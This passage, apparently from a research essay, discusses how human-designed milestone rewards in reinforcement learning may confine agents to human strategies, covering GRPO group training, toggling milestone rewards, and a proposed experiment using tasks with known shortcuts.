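A weak outcome signal removes that protection. If an agent almost never succeeds, or if success earns very little reward, milestones largely determine what it learns. The Atari agents that learned from YouTube videos suggest how much this can lower an agent's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded only for checkpoints scored about a third less than the one also rewarded for game points, though it still scored far above an average player.

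Milestones designed by people are most likely to limit agents to human strategies on difficult tasks, which are also where agents most need milestones. With GRPO, making the milestone reward smaller doesn't remove this limit when every attempt in a group fails. An agent that sets its own subgoals could find a different route from the annotator's, but it may choose easy subgoals.

Permanent milestone rewards make the problem worse because they keep favouring the human route after the agent is good enough to compare alternatives. Removing them later helps only if the agent still tries other routes. AlphaStar's training suggests another option, switching the rewards on and off throughout. With GRPO, a developer could reward milestones in a quarter of the groups and only outcomes in the rest. All attempts in a group would need the same rule, since otherwise some would score higher just because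 they were eligible for more reward. But whenever milestones were off, groups with no successes would again teach the agent nothing.

Researchers could test directly whether milestones hold agents to human strategies by choosing tasks with a known shortcut that annotators tend to miss, such as a search command that replaces several pages of browsing. One agent would train with the annotators' milestones and another with outcome reward alone, until neither was improving. The first agent would then continue training without milestones. If it found the shortcut and became faster or more successful, the milestones had probably been holding it back. If only the other agent found the shortcut, the first may have stopped exploring too early for removing the milestones to help. If neither found it, the milestones might not be the reason the first agent missed it.
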